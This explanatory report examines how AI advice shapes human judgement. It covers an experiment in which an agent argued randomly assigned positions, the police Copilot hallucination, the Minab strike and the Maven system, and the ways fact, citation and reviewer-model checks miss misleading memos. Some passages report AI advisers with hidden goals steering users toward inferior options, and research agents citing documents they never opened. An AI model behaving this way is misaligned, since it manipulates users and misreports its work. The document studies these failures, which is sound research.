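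Confidence was no better a guide to whether analysts had followed the agent. Analysts rated their confidence in the recommendation from 0 (about as good as a coin flip) to 100 (they would stake their professional reputation on it). Those who followed the agent on all four method choices averaged 71, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73.

Both averages look too high. The analysts answered the same question, and those who recommended extending or discontinuing the service split 61% to 39%. If one of those recommendations was right, at most 61% of these analysts were right, which is not much better than chance. Some may have meant only that they were confident their recommendation was defensible, which would have been reasonable. But a board that reads "I would stake my reputation on this" is likely to take it as confidence in the policy.

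### The value of an argument made to order

In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and Herdağdelen and colleagues think many analysts had no opinion at that point. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the alternative, and KIberblick quotes their conclusion that its influence came from "making the case for only one option". In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

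KIberblick compares this to anchoring. Anchoring fits the decisions where the agent spoke first, but it cannot explain why people who had already taken a side switched so often. They may have found the agent's argument persuasive, or seen that both options were acceptable and agreed with the agent to save effort. The trial does not distinguish between these explanations.

The agent's assigned preference was not evidence for the option it favored. Suppose an analyst thinks two comparison methods are equally likely to suit the farm data better. If the agent picks the better method 80% of the time, its support for a method has a likelihood ratio of 80% / 20% = 4 and should raise the analyst's belief in that method from 50% to 80%. If a coin flip determines which method the agent supports, the ratio is 50% / 50% = 1 and the analyst's belief should stay at 50%.

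The analysts did not know about the coin flip, so they were not irrational to give the agent's opinion some weight. They may still have given too much weight to how well it argued. If an agent can argue equally well for both options, a good argument from it for one of them is no reason to prefer that option. An analyst could check whether the agent can do this by asking it to argue for the other option.

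Any facts in the argument may still count. If the agent points out that operating costs rose sharply on enrolled farms, the analyst can check this in the data, and it matters whatever prompted the agent to mention it. The difficulty is that someone arguing for one side tends to mention only the facts that help. Suppose there are six independent facts, three favoring each method, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 for the method it favors:

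| Facts the analyst sees | Combined ratio for the first method | Belief in the first method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| All six | 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1 | 50% |
| Only the three that favor it | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | about 89% |

Every fact in the last row is true, and the analyst weighs each one correctly. The analyst's error is to treat the three facts as if the agent had selected them without regard to which side they helped.

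The ratio of 1 has one exception. The agent's instructions allowed it to abandon its assigned position if the data clearly contradicted that position, so its continued support was some evidence that the option was not plainly wrong. That would help an analyst avoid a bad method, but not choose between two good ones.

Likelihood ratios do not apply to some of these choices. For example, whether to count every farm equally depends on what the board wants, not on facts about the farms. The agent's argument could remind the analyst of a reason for equal weighting, such as fairness to small farmers, but only the board could say how much fairness mattered.

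### Whether following the agent did any harm

The researchers designed the choices so that both options were defensible. No analyst who followed the agent accepted wrong advice on method, and many saved time. A board that does not mind which of two sound methods its analyst uses has little reason to object if an AI chooses between them.

The strongest apparent argument for using the agent comes from a comparison with people who worked without it. Anthropic's team had recruited 61 analysts, and blind reviewers assessed the work of all of them:

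| | With the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 50 | 11 |
| Analyses with serious flaws | 3 (6%) | 6 (55%) |
| Median time | 65 minutes | 90 minutes |

The 11 analysts chose to work without AI rather than being randomly assigned to do so, and they may have differed from the others in skill, training or familiarity with the software. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, because if the nine flawed analyses had been spread at random among the 61 people, six or more would have fallen in the group of 11 only about once in 1,800 tries. But we can't tell from this whether the agent prevented mistakes or weaker analysts declined to use it. With only 11 people, the rate of serious flaws among similar analysts could also plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to four-fifths.

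*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports contrary evidence from 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science hiring test from a major American company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts were more often willing to finish less so that they could break the test into parts and examine the agent's output. This study is also small, and participants chose how much to delegate, so neither result settles whether agents make analysis more reliable.

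Experts can catch invalid work by examining the agent's output, but this habit might not have reduced the influence of the agent's assigned opinion. An analyst could check every line of code for the farm program, find nothing wrong and still have let the agent decide whose gains counted most. Turner worries that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices its author barely considered. He wants to be able to explain why each choice fits the question and how other choices would change the conclusion.

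Track record supports deferring to an accurate diagnostic system because a hospital can count how often its diagnoses turn out to be right. That argument does not apply to the choice between total harvest and fairness to small farmers, where no such count is possible. The agent's good record on calculations may justify letting it do them, but it gives the agent no special authority on what the cooperative should value.

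Hidden influence is more dangerous when one option is worse. In a September 2026 experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 233 people rated options for everyday financial or emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI adviser. Two of the three advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, such as a product that locks the buyer into a subscription. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these two advisers shifted preferences towards the inferior options by as much as 38 points on financial decisions and 20 points on emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called them helpful. This experiment measures a different risk from Anthropic's, because these advisers had a goal that conflicted with the user's, while Anthropic's agent was told to be honest. But both experiments suggest that people's satisfaction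 with an adviser is a poor test of whether it has steered them well.

### Limits of the trial

Claude Code is not normally instructed to defend a randomly chosen option as strongly as it can. Without that instruction, it might present both sides or mention its preference only briefly, and analysts might follow it less. The 86% is therefore best read as showing how much an agent influences analysts when it argues honestly for one side, rather than how much AI usually influences analysis.

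The trial also used a single task with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to agriculture, so many had no settled view about how to measure a farm's productivity. An agricultural economist who had spent years on that question would probably be harder to persuade. The trial's finding on experience does not rule this out, because it compared only people working outside their own field.

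Low stakes may have mattered too. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, calls the task fairly value-neutral and hypothesizes that people resist more when a decision is important to them or when the AI's bias conflicts with their own. The 60% switching rate shows that analysts would give up a stated preference, but few people are likely to have strong feelings about how a fictional cooperative weights its farms.

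Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan limits researchers' freedom to choose a favorable analysis afterwards, but doing so this late offers less protection than doing so before recruitment. The 72-point effect is too large for a reasonable change in the analysis to remove. The borderline result on the recommendation calls for more caution.

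### One default for many analysts

An agent without assigned opinions still tends to choose particular options. When the researchers ran one on the same task without telling it what to favor, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Five choices with two options each allow 32 combinations, so an agent choosing at random would choose any particular combination in about 3% of runs.

In the trial, the coin flips gave different analysts different advice, so deference made their conclusions vary. In ordinary work, many analysts use the same model and may receive the same advice, in which case the same amount of deference would make them agree more often. Suppose they all use an agent with the same preferences and each follows it 86% of the time, independently of the others. Two analysts would then agree on any one method choice 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²) and on all four about 33% of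 the time, compared with about 6% if they chose at random.

A board could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation. Suppose the board sees a 50% chance that the advisory service is worth extending, and three analysts each recommend extending it. If each recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the analysts worked independently, the combined ratio is 27 and the board's estimate should rise to about 96%. If all three adopted the same agent's choices, the second and third recommendations add no evidence, so the ratio stays at 3 and the estimate should rise only to 75%. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of "false consensus", including in reviews of whether AI systems are safe.

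Real analysts would fall somewhere between these extremes, and AI does not always produce uniform results. Serafin Grundl compared AI agents with human economists on the same causal questions. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), the median estimates were similar, and the AI's results varied substantially between runs. The human estimates included more extreme values. The AI may have produced fewer of these because it made fewer mistakes or because it overlooked unusual but defensible approaches, and we cannot tell which from the spread of the estimates alone.

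Human analysts also have shared and personal biases. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites a reanalysis in which researchers' attitudes to immigration were a major reason why teams got different results from the same data. When the 2026 study gave two coding agents an anti-immigration belief, the average estimate for each barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Using AI agents by default could therefore remove some of the variation that comes from analysts' politics. But readers would also lose a warning, because disagreement between teams shows that the conclusion depends on how someone did the analysis.

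Whoever sets the default gains influence over everyone who follows it. Lasser points out that a company could write its values into the hidden instructions of every agent its staff use. Each employee would remain formally free to decide, but the company would still steer the organization. She sees possible benefits if the instructions are public, since people could then inspect what an organization tells its agents to favor. But an AI developer can also train preferences into the model itself, where they are much harder to inspect. Lasser fears a "monoculture" of decisions in which the same mistake spreads everywhere at once.

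## A police assessment and a military strike: AI outputs in official decisions

The farm trial involved one analyst and one agent. In a police force or an army, several people may handle an AI's output before anyone acts on it, and the person who decides may not know that an AI was involved. Investigators have examined two such decisions, a ban on football supporters in England and a missile strike in Iran. Neither was an experiment, so nobody can be certain what the officials would have done without AI.

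### The match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. Three weeks earlier, the city's Safety Advisory Group, in which the council, the police and others discuss safety at events, had decided to bar Maccabi's supporters. The group relied mainly on the advice of West Midlands Police.

The group met again on 24 October, after the government had pressed for other options, and the police gave it a written report. The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. Cooke (2026), writing as chief inspector of constabulary, reports in the letter *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that an interviewee from the force traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.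 The interviewee called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a false statement that a language model generates.

The silver commander, who was in charge of tactics, prepared the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. Some of its contents had never passed through the force's intelligence structure, and the officer responsible for intelligence did not help prepare it. Cooke concluded that the force had not properly validated all the material. Much of the report concerned disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, so his inspectors compared its claims with official Dutch reports and the accounts of Dutch police.

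| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | No such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch police said 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 for a match in Paris |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan was thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver |
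| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer lost some hearing |

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, did not know where the West Ham line had come from. According to the Home Affairs Committee's parliamentary inquiry report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), he first attributed it to "social media scraping". In January he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that the line came from a Google search, although others in the force already knew about Copilot. He corrected his evidence six days later. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, and later saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had initially told him about it.

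### How much Copilot's claims weighed

The fictitious match cannot have caused the ban, because the group decided on 16 October, eight days before the report. At most, the match helped keep the ban in place when the group reconsidered.

Copilot may have had more influence through other claims. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The committee understands that some AI-derived information went into a letter that the gold commander, who set the overall strategy, wrote to the group's chair on 10 October. The police did not repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the group on 16 October, but Cooke points out that the commanders would have had those errors in mind when they recommended the ban.

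Even so, the force seems to have preferred a ban before it wrote that letter. Its officers first planned to admit the visiting fans, but changed their position after a video call with Dutch police on 1 October and a review of the Dutch reports. On 8 October the gold commander asked the group to reconsider whether away supporters should attend. The chair asked for a clearer rationale the next day, and the force replied with the letter. Neither Cooke nor the committee says when the Copilot query was made. If it came after the change of position, it supplied reasons for a conclusion the officers had already reached.

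The officers also had real evidence of danger. In early September they received high-confidence intelligence of local tension, including calls for people to "arm themselves" before the match. Cooke was satisfied that the match was high-risk. A ban was possible without Copilot. However, the genuine intelligence pointed largely to a threat against Maccabi's fans, while the police focused on a threat from those fans when they made their case to the group.

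Cooke and the committee both blame confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for a view one already holds. The pattern of errors supports them. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report, and all seven about Amsterdam make the disorder or the fans look worse. If each error had been equally likely to make them look better or worse, the chance of all seven making them look worse would be 1 in 128. That figure overstates the evidence for bias, because the errors were not independent and Cooke did not list every one, but carelessness alone would probably have produced a few errors in the fans' favor.

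Confirmation bias and automation bias are hard to separate here, because an officer might believe a false claim either because a computer produced it or because it fits what the officer already thinks. The force had reviewed Dutch reports that contradicted the claim about the river, so automation bias is a possible explanation. But the published evidence does not show which of the Amsterdam claims came from Copilot. The figure of 5,000 officers, which Guildford called a "professional assumption", shows that people in the force could overstate the case without AI.

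### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children.

American forces were using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combines radar, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield and proposes ways to strike. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before.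 At that pace, the share of mistaken targets would have to fall by 90% to keep the number of mistakes the same.

Press reports agree most closely that the intelligence was outdated. The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that it had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The building was reviewed several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. The legal affairs site Just Security notes that several outlets have reported a preliminary military finding that outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency caused a targeting error.

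Three sources told CNN that senior officials disregarded repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to a summary in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and that Maven then included it among the recommended targets, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They also said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

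凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, says some of the staff mistakenly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence on possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

If that account is right, the staff made the same kind of omission error as Skitka's students did when their aid failed to announce an event. A missing warning is reassuring only if the software checks for the problem. Suppose 10% of the entries in a target database are out of date, and a program flags 80% of those and 5% of the current ones. The absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 20% / 95%, or about 0.21, which lowers the chance that an entry is out of date from 10% to about 2%. If the program does not check the age of its data, the ratio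 is 1 and the chance stays at 10%, but an unflagged entry would look the same on the screen.

Other sources put the responsibility on people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* observes that human reviewers with the same outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the site was military, unless they compared old satellite photographs with new ones. This is a strong argument against blaming the software for the false label, which existed before Maven used it. But people may still have relied too much on Maven, since someone who trusted it less might have asked for the comparison.

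The Decoder also reports that Maven incorporated Anthropic's Claude. That alone does not show that Claude had any part in selecting the school.

### What official inquiries have published

O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike. Accounts of its inquiry therefore come from unnamed officials. Different outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement may add little evidence. Retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, Maven could have influenced that decision, as the agent influenced decisions in the farm trial.

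The United Nations mission published its report in September. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission found that the school building itself was the target and rejected the possibility that missiles aimed at the neighboring base had hit it by accident. This is consistent with the account of the outdated record, because officers who believed the building was military would also have aimed at it deliberately. The finding does not establish what the officers believed or whether AI contributed to that belief.

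The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, but news reports differ on which one. EconoTimes quotes the crime of making a civilian object the target of an attack, while Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) quotes a statement about indiscriminate attacks that also covers a second strike.

Based on the published evidence, American forces probably struck the school, and outdated records probably contributed. People close to the inquiry have credibly alleged over-reliance on Maven, but no official document has confirmed that over-reliance or shown that the strike would not have happened without it.

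### Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

If staff misunderstood what Maven checked, knowing more about AI might have helped. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how such knowledge relates to reliance on AI in a national security task. In their preregistered survey experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received a suggestion that the researchers said came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

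People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate their ability. Task difficulty, self-confidence and the source of the advice also affected people's choices.

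A short introductory course could therefore make some officials rely on AI too much. The experiment does not prove that it would, because the researchers did not assign knowledge of AI at random, and people who know a lot about AI differ from others in education, occupation and other ways. The participants were also members of the public who looked at pictures of aircraft, with no lives at stake and no superior waiting for an answer. General knowledge of AI may not have helped in Minab, where the relevant question was whether this particular system checked the age of its records, which even an AI expert would have to look up.

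### Misreading an adversary in a crisis

People can eventually find out whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, but an adversary's intentions are harder to establish because preparations for defense often look like preparations for attack. Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders tend to fit ambiguous signals to what they already expect. Generative AI could plausibly strengthen this tendency. This is a theory that combines Jervis's argument with findings from other tasks, and it doesn't describe any known crisis.

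Suppose a neighboring state moves fuel trucks towards the border, and an official who fears an invasion asks a language model whether this fits preparations for one. The model replies, correctly, that armies usually move fuel before they attack. The official did not ask how often armies also move fuel for exercises, and the reply does not mention it. If trucks move before 90% of attacks and 60% of exercises, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and the official should raise an estimated 5% chance of attack to only about 7%.

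Users of an ordinary chatbot had a similar problem in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle. A crisis adds time pressure, and the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment relied on AI more when they had to hurry. The official's response can also create new evidence. If the official puts troops on alert, the neighbor may see a threat and reinforce the border, and the first government may take that as proof that it was right. If both governments use similar models and ask similarly fearful questions, each could become surer of the other's hostility even though neither intends to attack.

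The same tools could also reduce misunderstanding. An official could ask a model for the most likely peaceful explanation of an adversary's actions and for signs that would distinguish it from an attack. The model can answer in seconds, while tired staff might think of only one explanation. People have also made these mistakes without generative AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. To test whether language models increase or reduce misunderstanding, researchers could give officials the same simulated crisis with and without a model, and compare their estimates of the adversary's intentions with those written into the scenario.

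### What a chain of command adds

An analyst can forget which idea came from an AI, and others in the organization who read the analyst's work may never have known. The West Midlands officers who ran the Copilot search and used its result could have doubted it, but the Safety Advisory Group saw a statement from the police. To challenge it, the group's members would have had to question a police force, which is much harder than questioning a chatbot. Cooke adds that the force sent an unusually large number of senior officers to the meetings and made its case so emphatically that the members had little choice but to accept it.

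Claims also became stronger as the police repeated them. The gold commander's letter of 10 October gave the number of Dutch officers as 2,000, and the report two weeks later gave it as 5,000. The report described 500 to 600 Maccabi fans as "apparently intentionally targeting Muslim communities". In a letter to the Home Affairs Committee on 21 November, the force dropped "apparently" and wrote that the fans had "deliberately targeted" those communities, although nobody had found better evidence. Officers also based their messages to the press on the report, so its errors reached the public as the view of the police.

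People at each level seem to have relied on the level below. Guildford told the committee that he had no concerns about the chief inspector who had spoken to the Dutch police. The elected police and crime commissioner, whose job is to hold the chief constable to account, said he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, but in the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted the intelligence. The committee understood why the group had not wanted to second-guess the police, but pointed out that the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

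This kind of deference is often reasonable, because an organization would get little done if everyone repeated everyone else's work. It becomes a problem when each level overestimates how much the others have checked. Suppose four levels handle a document, and a proper check at any of them would catch 60% of false claims. If all four check independently, only 0.4⁴, or about 3%, of false claims get through. If the first level checks and the other three trust it, 40% get through, even though the document carries the same four signatures. The person at the top, who believes that three others have already checked, expects only about 6% of false claims to remain and sees little reason to check again.

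In the Minab case, the analyst's 2019 correction was not passed up. It stayed in a separate tool, while the old label remained in the database officers used to develop targets. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI can speed up that type of error if it merely copies existing military tasks. He thinks it matters more that someone checks the results afterwards than whether a human or a machine made the decision.

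British officials have begun to act on the police case. In August 2026, the IOPC (2026), which investigates police misconduct, announced that it was examining the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate's final report recommends that members of safety advisory groups declare when they have used AI and always have a person verify its output. The inspectorate also wants chief constables to set up robust checks on intelligence prepared with AI. A declaration would have told the Birmingham group that the West Ham match came from Copilot, but it would not have exposed the figure of 5,000 officers if that came from an assumption by the police.

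## What content checks find and miss in a misleading memo

Checking the police report's facts would have shown that the West Ham match never took place. The problem with the compliance officer's memo about a supplier's safety tests is harder to detect, because every sentence in it is true, comes from a real document and is harmless. But the memo presents one letter from a former technician as three findings, which can make the chance of falsified tests look like about 47% instead of 18%.

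Most safeguards for AI output are content-focused. They test whether a text is harmful, false or unsourced, not how much belief it warrants or how someone will use it. The memo would pass all the common ones:

| Safeguard | Input | What it tests | Why the memo passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-content classifier | The text | Whether the text belongs to a banned category, such as instructions for violence | It is an ordinary business document |
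| Fact detector | Each statement and a reference text | Whether the reference supports the statement | The letter supports all three findings |
| Citation check | Each statement and the source it cites | Whether the source exists, is relevant and supports the statement | The letter is real and contains all three |
| Disclaimer | None | Nothing about this memo | The same warning appears on good and bad memos |
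| Review for errors by a person or second model | The memo and sometimes its sources | Whether anything in it is wrong | It contains no false statement |

### Checking one statement at a time

A harmful-content classifier sorts text into categories and flags or blocks text in the banned ones. Developers could add a category for misleading text. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests for language models, describes a detector that labels some responses "partially truthful", for example because they omit something. But to apply a category for misleading text, a classifier would need information that the text leaves out. In this case, nothing in the memo shows that honest suppliers also have aggrieved former staff who write such letters.

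Fact detectors look more promising, since they compare a text with a source. According to *TriQua* (2026), the dominant method breaks a long text into small units and verifies each one. *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains how one such measure, FActScore, works:

score = statements that the source supports / all statements

The memo scores 3 out of 3, and a memo that restated the letter in ten ways would score 10 out of 10. FActScore assumes that all facts are equally important and that information in the source does not overlap, but the memo's problem is overlap.

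Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested detectors on misleading texts made of true statements. They reordered the events in 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. In one original summary, a man is violent towards his girlfriend, who then leaves him and goes out with someone else. The altered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

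FActScore ranked true summaries above altered ones about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The best method, which asked GPT-4o mini to judge the whole text, did so 64% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but they would not fix FActScore's problem, which is that a list of separate facts does not preserve their order. Zheng and colleagues improved on the older fact-by-fact methods by also checking the order of events. Checking the order would not help with the memo, because its events are already in the correct order.

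*SoK* (2026), a survey of fact-checking with formal logic, cites an observation by Chan and colleagues that a logically sound claim can still mislead because readers infer more than the premises support. No sentence in the memo puts the chance of falsification at 47%. The officer arrives at that figure by counting the letter three times, or by overlooking innocent explanations or how rare falsification is. A check of each sentence cannot find these faults because it doesn't test whether the memo as a whole supports the conclusion.

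The fault also depends on what the reader already knows. The memo gives no new evidence to an officer who has read the letter, so that officer's estimate should stay at 18%. If the officer treats the memo as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the estimate rises to about 31%. A colleague who has never seen the letter can correctly treat the memo the same way. A program that receives only the text cannot distinguish these readers.

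Language models, like people, can accept conclusions that true fragments of evidence don't support. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that models often did this, even after a second model's review. They also found that checking whether the evidence directly supported a conclusion made the models' decisions more accurate.

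### Whether citations support the claims

A citation check can test several different things. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, asked 14 models to research and write cited reports. They then tested whether each link worked, whether the page was about the right subject and whether it supported the claim. Results for four of the models show how far apart these can be:

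| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Nearly all the links worked, so a working link was almost no evidence that the page supported the claim. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

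The scoring was strict. A citation at the end of a passage counted for every uncited sentence before it, even those the model may not have meant to source, and a claim failed if the judge was uncertain. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports much better results on another benchmark, with accuracy from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. A product's true rate therefore depends heavily on the task and the scoring rule.

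The memo would pass even a perfect citation check. A careful reader might notice that all three findings cite the same letter. If the memo instead cited the letter, a manager's email forwarding it and the minutes of a meeting about it, the evidence would appear to come from three sources but would be no stronger. Onweller and colleagues' program would not detect the repetition in either version, because it evaluates each claim and citation separately.

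Readers rarely open cited sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary, led to a click on a source cited in it. In a study of chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users were most likely to check ChatGPT's references, but they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

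These figures don't prove that people are careless about important decisions, since someone who looks up an actor's age has little reason to open a source. But in a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 academic peer reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references. Convenience seems to matter a great deal, since nearly all of Warren and colleagues' participants opened at least some of the evidence when it was one click away on the same page.

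The AI may not have opened the sources either. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 had opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna worked almost entirely from short excerpts in search results, which can leave out a study's limitations. Readers who don't open a source because they assume the AI has read it may be wrong.

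### A warning under every answer

Many chatbots display a warning that the AI may make mistakes. The same warning appears under sound and unsound memos, so it gives the officer no reason to doubt this memo more than any other. A note that all three findings come from one letter would be much more useful, but someone would first have to notice the shared source.

A general warning could still make people more careful, but the evidence so far is discouraging, although it comes from a different kind of AI error. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that agreed too readily with its users. Detailed labels, which explained how such an AI behaves and affects people, changed what participants thought of it, but none of the labels made them less susceptible to its advice. The paper cites a similar result for political discussions.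 It raises, but does not answer, the question of whether warnings about factual mistakes are equally weak.

Disclaimers might even increase trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, suggests that people stop noticing a warning they see constantly, or take it as a sign of honesty. The study of sycophantic AI adds that a label may give users a false sense of understanding how the system works. These explanations are plausible but not established. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, describes the effect of small disclaimers on public trust as unknown.

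A warning about mistakes also directs attention to the wrong problem here. An officer who heeds it will check the memo for false statements, find none, and perhaps trust the memo more.

### Review by someone who has seen the answer

A human reviewer, unlike a fact detector, can ask whether the conclusion follows, but knowing the AI's answer may affect how the reviewer looks for evidence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this with 106 freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers to 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; the actual rate was 75%.

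For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and gave a new estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even among participants who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

All this work did not measurably improve accuracy. Participants were right on 73% to 74% of the questions, about the same as if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. Ten other people who researched the questions without AI also averaged 73%. Giving half of the main participants a list of AI-written questions to guide their research did not improve their results.

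Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become surer of the AI's final answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. An officer checking the memo could make the same error. The officer who looks up its three findings will confirm each one, and three confirmations can seem like strong support, although they all trace back to one letter.

The experiment does not prove this explanation, because non-experts researching difficult questions can also come across misleading material, which would make anyone more confident in a wrong answer. Participants showed some ability to detect errors, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answers when those answers were wrong.

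An earlier experiment in the same paper tested a possible remedy. In it, 192 people discussed four questions with a chatbot, and half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate overall, and their probability estimates were somewhat worse on average. The chatbot was usually right, and reading both sides made people more hesitant to follow it.

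### Review by a second model

A second model can review every memo without getting tired, and may know more statistics than the officer, but whether it uses that knowledge depends on how the evidence is presented. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models claims with impossible statistics. One claim reported a survey of 2,400 people with a confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, at least 50 times too narrow. When shown such a claim alone and told to review the statistics, every model identified this flaw at least 95% of the time. No model found a subtler flaw, an impossibly low p-value, in more than 23% of reviews.

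The models also criticized every valid claim, so an objection alone was no evidence of a problem. A user would have to judge whether the specific objection was right.

Pradhan and Goley then put the same claims into a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed, and asked each model for a single estimate. They measured a source's influence by how far the estimate moved towards it, similar to the weight-of-advice measure used for people. Adding impossible statistics to a source that described a plausible method increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones. Sometimes a model's reasoning included a remark that the numbers looked suspicious, but its estimate still relied on the source.

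Telling the models to verify the statistics made some of them trust impossible figures less, but they also trusted valid figures less. The researchers call this blanket skepticism. That description is too harsh for at least Claude Opus 4.5, whose reliance on the source fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by only 0.05 for valid ones, on a scale where 1 means fully adopting the source's estimate. Stronger models are now available and may be more discerning.

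A reviewer model may also rate its own writing too highly. Onweller and colleagues cite earlier research that found this bias, known as self-enhancement, in models that judge text. If the same model writes and approves the memo, its approval is weaker evidence than an independent reviewer's.

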